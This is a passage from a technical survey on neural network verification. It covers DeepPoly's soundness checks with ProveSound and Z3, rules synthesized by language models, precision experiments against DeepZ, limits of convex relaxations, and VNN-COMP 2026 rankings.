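The order of addition matters because hardware and software libraries can add the same terms in different orders. In single precision, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 is 1. A verifier that uses the second order makes no rounding error, so interval analysis returns [1, 1] even with outward rounding. This interval excludes 0, the output of a network that uses the first order. Precision also matters, since both orders give 1 in double precision.

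Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) studied this gap in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output and practically sound if it bounds the output the deployed network computes. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and use this to mislead a verifier, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because they designed the networks for this purpose, the experiments show that a proof can fail in deployment, but not how often this happens with ordinary networks.

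### Checking a rule for all inputs

Even in exact arithmetic, DeepPoly's results can be trusted only if the rules it uses are sound. A programmer who changes DeepPoly to make it faster may alter those rules without noticing, and the original soundness proof then no longer applies.

ConstraintFlow, a language for describing verifiers, makes the rules short enough to check automatically. Singh, Sarita and colleagues contrast its 13-line description of DeepPoly with an existing implementation that takes thousands of lines of C. The first line of the description lists a neuron's four bounds and the conditions on them, and the remaining lines give the rule for each operation.

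A tool called ProveSound, which Singh, Sarita and colleagues presented in 2025, translates each rule into a logical formula for the solver Z3. For an unstable ReLU with input p and output c, the formula has these parts:

- Assumptions: l ≤ p ≤ u, l < 0 < u and c = max(0, p).
- Claims: 0 ≤ c ≤ u and c ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l).

Z3 treats all four letters as unknown real numbers and searches for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate a claim. If it proves that none exist, the rule is sound for every interval.

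If the rule contains a mistake, Z3 can find values that expose it. The upper line in ConstraintFlow's description is u·p/(u − l) − u·l/(u − l). If the minus sign between the fractions were mistyped as a plus, then at l = −1, u = 1 and p = 1 the line would have height 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is below the ReLU's output of 1.

The formula describes only one ReLU and its input, so the result applies to any ReLU in any network. Affine and pooling rules can have many inputs, so ProveSound needs a limit on the number. The main experiments set this limit at 2,048 neurons for affine rules and 10 for pooling. The proof covers networks with any number of layers, as long as each layer stays within the limit. Singh, Sarita and colleagues also tested affine rules with up to 8,192 neurons, or more than 64 million weights in a layer.

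### The loop annotation is the induction hypothesis

Back-substitution is harder to check because it is a loop whose number of steps depends on the network, and ProveSound cannot run through every possible number of steps. The programmer therefore annotates the loop with a loop invariant, a statement that must hold throughout the loop.

For lower bounds, the annotation is `e <= n`, where e is the current expression and n is the neuron being bounded. This is the induction hypothesis b_s(x) ≤ x_i from the hand proof. The steps correspond as follows:

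| Hand proof | ProveSound |
|---|---|
| b_1 is L_i, so b_1(x) ≤ x_i | The starting expression satisfies e ≤ n |
| If b_s(x) ≤ x_i, then b_(s+1)(x) ≤ x_i | If e ≤ n before a replacement step, then e ≤ n after it |
| The final constant is l_i, so l_i ≤ x_i | Inserting the input intervals into e gives a number that is at most n |

Z3 checks the replacement step with unknown coefficients and bounds, so its result is not limited to one network. Upper bounds use the annotation `e >= n`.

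These checks do not show that the loop ends, so Singh, Sarita and colleagues prove termination separately for every well-typed ConstraintFlow program on a finite network. They list the neurons in network order and give each a binary digit, which is 1 if the loop still has to process that neuron. Replacing a neuron changes its digit to 0 and can change only earlier neurons' digits to 1. If later neurons have the more significant digits, the binary number falls at every step, so the loop must stop. The hand proof uses the same idea when it tracks the largest index in the expression.

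The programmer has to supply a useful annotation. A statement such as `0 <= 0` would pass both checks of the loop but would not constrain the final expression, so ProveSound could not prove the bound. ProveSound can therefore fail to verify a sound rule that contains a loop. Singh, Sarita and colleagues prove that it can verify every sound rule within the size limits that has no loops or calls to an external optimizer.

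### What the solver checked

The 2025 experiments covered DeepPoly and CROWN, which share one description, and five other analyses. IBP is plain interval analysis, and DeepZ, RefineZono and Hybrid Zonotope use zonotopes. Vegas also works backwards from the output, and the table gives the times for its backward rules. Each time is the number of seconds Z3 took to prove a correct rule.

| Analysis | ReLU | Affine, 2,048 neurons | Max-pooling, 10 neurons |
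|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 | 541 | 4 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 855 | 365 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 376 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | not tested | 11 |
| Vegas, backward | 0.6 | 25 | not tested |

DeepPoly's affine rule took the longest to check, at fifteen minutes, because its loop requires extra queries. That is still manageable, since each rule needs checking only once, not for every network. In the 2024 experiments, the same check took 1,773 seconds (about 30 minutes) on the same type of processor.

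To test whether the method catches mistakes, Singh, Sarita and colleagues inserted random faults into correct rules. The 2024 paper lists four kinds:

- replacing an operation with a similar one, such as + with − or max with min;
- using the wrong bound, such as u instead of l;
- calling a different function that takes the same types of input;
- confusing a neuron with its input.

The solver detected the unsoundness in every case. In the 2024 results, finding a fault in an affine or pooling rule always took less time than proving the correct version because, according to the paper, one counterexample is enough. In the 2025 results, however, a fault in DeepPoly's max-pooling rule took 1,396 seconds to find, seven times as long as proving the correct rule. The faults were also random, and the mistakes programmers make may be subtler.

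ProveSound can also check variants of DeepPoly, such as one with a slightly improved max-pooling rule. The original rule copies an input only if its lower bound is greater than every other input's upper bound. The new rule also copies it if its lower bound equals the largest of those upper bounds. For inputs in [0, 1], [1, 2] and [2, 3], the third input is always the maximum, but the original rule doesn't copy it because its lower bound only equals the second input's upper bound.

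Another variant, SymPoly, writes the lower slope of an unstable ReLU as (1 + s)/2, where s can be any value in [−1, 1]. A single check then covers every slope from 0 to 1, as the hand proof does.

ProveSound checks whether a rule is sound, not how precise it is. For example, the published DeepPoly rule for HardSwish, an activation function made of a flat piece, a curve and a straight line, uses the upper bound f(u)·(x − l) when l is below −3 and u is positive, where f is HardSwish. On [−4, 4] this bound is 4·(x + 4), which reaches 32 at x = 4, although the function is only 4 there. Dividing by u − l would give 0.5·x + 2, which is a valid upper bound on this interval and equals 4 at x = 4. Both bounds are sound, so the solver does not reject the looser one.

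### What the check leaves out

ProveSound does not check the rules for sigmoid and tanh, so it does not address the gap in the printed proof for these functions. ConstraintFlow can express the rules, but the exponential function may make the resulting formulas undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle all of them. Singh, Sarita and colleagues suggest solvers that allow a small numerical tolerance as a possible extension.

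The formulas also use real numbers, and the 13-line description contains no interval coefficients or outward rounding. A rule that passes is therefore sound only for exact arithmetic, as in the hand proofs. The result also depends on the correctness of the Python program that generates the formulas, the written proof that these formulas represent every network within the size limits, and Z3.

ProveSound checks the description of a verifier, not the code that runs. The Neuton compiler narrows this gap, because Singh, Sarita and colleagues prove that its translation into matrix code preserves the description's meaning. Users must still trust that the compiler implements the translation correctly and that rounding in the matrix code does not make the verifier unsound. An existing verifier written by hand in C or Python benefits from the check only if it follows the same rules.

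Checking the existing code directly would be much harder. Singh, Sarita and colleagues consider program verifiers such as Dafny unsuitable for this because the main libraries are large and rely on features such as pointer arithmetic. They also argue that verifying these analyses only by hand or with automated theorem provers is impractical because the analyses are so complex.

A proof assistant, which checks every step of a human-written proof, could remove some of the limits. The induction for back-substitution works for sums of any length, so a formal version would not have to limit the number of neurons. It could also include sigmoid, whose proof needs only a few facts about the shape of the curve. The formal proof would not cover rounding or the running code unless the formalization modelled them too.

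### Rules written by language models

Automatic checking allows rules to come from an unreliable source, such as a language model. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) have language models write rules in ConstraintFlow and use ProveSound to decide which to keep.

The model receives a description of the function and the abstract domain, the grammar of the language, and two verified examples, one for addition and one for affine steps. It proposes several candidates at once. A program checks them for errors such as missing brackets or undefined names, and a second model tries to repair any errors the program finds. ProveSound then tests the valid candidates.

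If no candidate is sound, Gu and colleagues score each one by how far it is from being sound, because a pass-or-fail result would give the model little information for its next attempt. Any sound rule scores 0. The best candidate so far goes into the next prompt with its counterexamples. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process reaches a sound rule in finitely many steps. In practice, the program stops after a maximum number of attempts, even if it hasn't found one.

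They illustrate the method with DeepPoly and HardSigmoid, using the open model Llama 4 Maverick. HardSigmoid is 0 up to x = −3, rises along x/6 + 1/2, and stays at 1 from x = 3 onwards. An interval such as [−6, 6] contains both bends, which makes it easy to choose a wrong line. The chord joining the ends of the graph, x/12 + 1/2, is not an upper bound. A counterexample is x = 3, where the chord is at 0.75 and the function is at 1. The line through (−6, 0) and (3, 1), which is (x + 6)/9, is a valid upper bound. By symmetry, (x + 3)/9 is a valid lower bound.

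HardSigmoid is a weaker test of the model's originality than Gu and colleagues suggest. They chose it because, according to them, the literature contained no DeepPoly rule for it that is sound on all intervals, so the model could not recall one. But the ProveSound paper, which shares two authors with theirs, had already reported a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid that Z3 verified in 2.2 seconds.

They report that their system matches the quality of handwritten rules for common functions and finds precise, sound rules for complex functions that the literature had not covered. ProveSound tests these rules in the same way as rules written by a person, so the soundness of an accepted rule does not depend on the language model. The definition of the function must still be correct. If someone enters the wrong formula for HardSigmoid, the solver can accept a rule that is sound only for that formula.

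## What experiments show about precision

In 2019, Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, excluding any that the network misclassified. They let every pixel change by up to ε and counted the images for which DeepPoly could prove that the network's answer stays the same. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. Some had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which prepares a network for perturbed inputs.

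"An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks" compares DeepPoly with three other programs. AI2 uses general-purpose zonotope rules, DeepZ uses zonotope rules designed for neural networks, and Fast-Lin bounds each ReLU between two parallel lines and substitutes these bounds backwards. On the smallest MNIST network, DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest, while AI2 was clearly the least precise and the slowest. DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster, so the remaining experiments compare DeepPoly only with DeepZ.

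The table shows the share of images proved robust on fully connected networks:

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FFNNMed, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | FFNNBig, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST | FFNNSigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST | FFNNTanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | FFNNSmall, ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
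| CIFAR-10 | FFNNMed, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | FFNNBig, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by up to 4 times on the MNIST networks with ReLU and up to 7 times on CIFAR-10.

The gaps for sigmoid and tanh depend heavily on ε. On the sigmoid network, the share of images DeepZ verifies begins to fall sharply at ε = 0.02, and the table gives the result at 0.03. The percentages also don't show how many robust images DeepPoly failed to verify. On FFNNMed, it failed to verify 31% of images. Some of these images may be robust, and others may have counterexamples.

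### Fewer unstable ReLUs

Singh and colleagues also counted the ReLUs that each analysis left unstable on two MNIST networks. DeepPoly always left fewer than DeepZ.

This helps because each ReLU found to be stable tightens the next layer's intervals, which can make more ReLUs stable.

In the running example, the zonotope analysis has to relax all four ReLUs, while DeepPoly relaxes only three. No sound analysis could relax fewer, because the inputs to those three ReLUs actually take both signs.

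### A proof for rotated images

DeepPoly takes a box of pixel values as its input region, but the rotated versions of an image don't form a box, so Singh and colleagues divided the range of angles. They proved that FFNNSmall classifies one image of a 3 correctly after any pixel change of up to 0.001 followed by any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees.

The proof split the 110 degrees of rotation into 220 batches of half a degree, and each batch into 300 intervals. An interval analysis of the rotation algorithm bounded every pixel for each interval, which gave a box. For each batch, the program then enclosed the 300 boxes in one larger box and ran DeepPoly on it. The whole proof took 220 runs of DeepPoly and about eight minutes.

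The proof required both levels of division. It failed with 220 batches and no finer intervals because the pixel bounds were too loose. It also failed with 10,000 fine intervals in a single batch. The pixel bounds were then accurate, but a box covering every angle also contains many images that are not rotations of the original.

### Where DeepZ proved more

Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than the other three programs on their benchmarks. Their own results contradict this. The table shows the large convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI, a method that uses abstract interpretation during training:

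| Dataset and network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ, seconds | DeepPoly, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

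DeepZ is ahead in the second row and tied in two others. One percentage point is about one image here, so that lead means little by itself. But DeepZ also proved slightly more images robust on the smaller ConvSmall network trained with DiffAI, for ε up to 0.10 on MNIST and at 0.008 on CIFAR-10. At larger perturbations DeepPoly was ahead again. On MNIST at ε = 0.12, it proved 70% of images robust and DeepZ proved 53%.

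Such cases are possible because neither domain contains the other, and a zonotope's lower line sometimes bounds an expression more tightly, as it does for x5 − 0.5·x3 in the running example. The training method may also matter, since DiffAI trains the network with zonotope rules, which could favor weights that zonotopes handle well. Singh and colleagues did not test this.

DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long as DeepZ on every convolutional network in the table. DeepZ's data structures made better use of the sparse connections in convolutional layers. GPUPoly later exploited this sparsity for DeepPoly.

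### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Using better lines to bound each ReLU, or using both lower lines instead of one, could make DeepPoly more precise. Salman and colleagues measured how much such changes could help at most. They used all three inequalities of the triangle around each unstable ReLU and solved linear programs to bound every neuron, not just the output. This gives the tightest bounds possible for methods that relax each ReLU separately in terms of its own input.

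The same limit applies to DeepPoly. The two lines it uses to bound a ReLU are two sides of the triangle, so DeepPoly's region contains the whole triangle. Tighter intervals in earlier layers can only shrink the triangles in later layers. The linear program's bound is therefore always at least as tight as DeepPoly's.

The experiments compared the best relaxation with a faster greedy algorithm by Wong and Kolter, which is related to DeepPoly but is a different program. They also included a gradient-based attack and an exact solver limited to one hour per image. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

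The main measure was the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, because every counterexample it finds is real. A verifier gives an upper bound by counting every image it cannot prove robust. The table shows the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Greedy algorithm |
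|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| With Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

The exact solver gives a range where it ran out of time on some images.

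In the third row, the best relaxation lowers the greedy algorithm's bound by about 10 percentage points, but the result is still 27 points above the solver's upper bound. Therefore, at least 27% of the test images are robust but cannot be proved robust by any relaxation of this kind.

The limit matters much less for the last two networks, which were trained with a relaxation. For the network at ε = 0.3, the best relaxation comes within 0.3 points of the exact answer and removes almost all of the greedy algorithm's excess. But this network misclassifies 39% of the images even without a perturbation.

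Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest perturbation that each method could prove harmless, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation that fooled the network in an attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one proved harmless. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. Part of this gap may come from the attack, since a stronger one might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

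### Ways around the limit

The limit applies only to relaxations that bound a ReLU's output in terms of its single input. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid it by using upper bounds in terms of the neurons before the affine step, and they prove that the improvement can grow in proportion to the number of inputs to that step.

A simple example shows how. Let y = max(0, x1 + … + xn), where n is even and each input lies in [−1, 1]. The sum ranges over [−n, n], so the usual upper line is:

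y ≤ 0.5·(x1 + … + xn) + n/2

When half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, their sum is 0 and so is y, but the line allows y to reach n/2. The tightest convex shape over all n inputs allows only y = 0, because this point is a corner of the box and a corner is never a mixture of other points in the box.

This shape can need exponentially many inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that, for a given point, a program can find the most useful one in time proportional to n.

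Other methods relax several neurons together, or calculate the error of a whole layer and subtract it, as Zelazny and colleagues do. Many verifiers instead split the problem into cases by the sign of a ReLU's input, so that the ReLU can be represented exactly in each case. In the running example, splitting on the signs of x3 and x4 lowers DeepPoly's upper bound for x7 from 3 to the true maximum of 2. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU the verifier splits.

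### Which functions DeepPoly can analyze exactly

Salman and colleagues took trained networks as given. The theorems in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* concern a different question, which is whether a function has any network that a relaxation can analyze without error. Two definitions make this exact:

- An analysis of a network is precise if, for every box of inputs, the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the output.
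- A relaxation can express a function if some finite ReLU network computes the function and the analysis of that network is precise.

The theorems cover continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 always use a lower slope of 0 or 1, respectively.

| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Two inputs, monotone and convex |
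|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | all | not all | not all | not all |
| DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 | all | all | left open | not all |
| Triangle | all | all | left open | not all |
| Several neurons jointly | all | all | all | not covered |

No ReLU network that computes |x| has a precise interval analysis, but the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has a precise DeepPoly-0 analysis. On [−1, 1], the two ReLUs have upper lines 0.5·x + 0.5 and −0.5·x + 0.5, which add up to 1. Their lower lines add up to 0, so the result is [0, 1], the true range. Interval analysis of the same network gives [0, 2].

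Precision depends on the choice of network too. The network −x + 2·max(0, x) also computes |x|, but DeepPoly-0 bounds its ReLU below by 0 and gets a lower bound of −1. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for both networks.

More generally, take a convex function with n linear pieces and the networks that compute it by adding a constant to a positively weighted sum of ReLUs of the form max(0, x − c) or max(0, c − x). Among networks with n − 1 ReLUs if the function has a flat piece, or n ReLUs if it doesn't, exactly one has a precise DeepPoly-0 analysis. With the triangle relaxation, the analysis is precise for 2^(n−1) networks, because a network that also has a suitable linear term can use a ReLU facing either way at each of the n − 1 bends.

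These results do not automatically extend to DeepPoly's area rule, which can choose different slopes for different ReLUs. For max(0, x) + max(0, −x) on [−1, 3], the rule uses the lower line x for the first ReLU and 0 for the second. The lower bound on the sum is therefore x, whose minimum on the interval is −1. The bound would be 0, the true minimum, if both ReLUs used slope 0 or both used slope 1.

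With two inputs, even the function max(x, y) is out of reach. No finite ReLU network for it has a precise triangle analysis, so none has a precise analysis with DeepPoly's looser constraints either. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite network has only finitely many linear regions. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a small neighborhood in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on that line.
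2. In this neighborhood, a network with a single ReLU, max(0, x − y), plus a linear term can replace the whole network without making the analysis less precise.
3. After rescaling the neighborhood, the only such network that computes the maximum is y + max(0, x − y). On [0, 1] × [0, 1], its upper bound is 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the maximum is 1.

The true range of max(x, y) over the box is easy to find because the function never decreases as x or y increases, so its minimum and maximum lie at two corners.

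The theorem rules out an analysis that is exact on every box, but the analysis can still be close. According to an earlier result cited in the paper, for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any chosen error, there is a ReLU network whose interval analysis is accurate to within that error. The same holds for DeepPoly-0, because its intervals are never wider than those of interval analysis. Such a network may be very different from one that ordinary training produces.

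### Use in current verifiers

Bounds like DeepPoly's now serve mostly as one component of a larger verifier. Le and colleagues note that complete verifiers often use fast bound propagation to rule out cases as they split the problem. If the bound proves the property in one case, the verifier needn't split that case further.

The most recent comparison is in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organizers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each property it correctly proved or refuted and lost 150 for a wrong answer. These are the first nine of the 13 tools:

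| Place | Tool | Main way of computing bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | CROWN with optimized slopes |
| 2 | vibecheck | optimized slopes, zonotopes and star sets |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | an abstraction inside a logic solver |
| 5 | NNV | star sets |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes |
| 7 | Bright | CROWN-type bounds with optimized slopes |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes and boxes |
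| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN, then optimized slopes |

Star sets resemble zonotopes but also allow linear constraints on the symbols. Four of the nine tools, including the top two, use the same kind of linear bounds as DeepPoly. The winner combines these bounds with case splitting and additional constraints, and uses an exact solver for smaller networks. Vibecheck was created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

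The ranking depends on fast code, good splitting and successful attacks as well as on the precision of the bounds. SuperSimple comes closest to a test of the bounds alone. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then optimizes the slopes, and stops if the property is still unproved. It never splits the problem, and it ran without a GPU. Its ninth place suggests that these bounds still settle a useful number of cases, but that the leading tools gain a lot from their additional techniques. PyRAT's third place shows that a verifier based on zonotopes can also rank highly.

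### Completing an analysis and proving a property

DeepPoly previously could not handle large networks because back-substitution took too much time and memory. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which reduces both. Scepter builds on the Neuton compiler and generates a separate program for each network architecture.

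The method works because the pattern of nonzero coefficients often depends only on how the network is connected. In a convolutional network, for example, the window sizes and strides determine the pattern, whatever the weights are. Scepter works out these patterns once and reuses the generated program for other weights and input regions, whereas a general program works them out again in every analysis.

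Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis of ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly program in the comparison completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both programs completed, Scepter was on average 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly and 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN.

An analysis that finishes and returns bounds proves robustness only if the lower bound on every score difference is positive. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program in exact arithmetic, so a single run is no more precise. If DeepPoly's bounds on ResNet50 are too loose to prove a property, a single run of Scepter can't prove it either, although it finishes sooner.

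A faster analysis can still lead to more proofs when a verifier splits the input region, because the verifier then has to analyze the same network many times. In one experiment, the same splitting procedure used either Scepter or auto_LiRPA to compute the DeepPoly bounds. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, it proved 68 properties with Scepter that timed out with auto_LiRPA.
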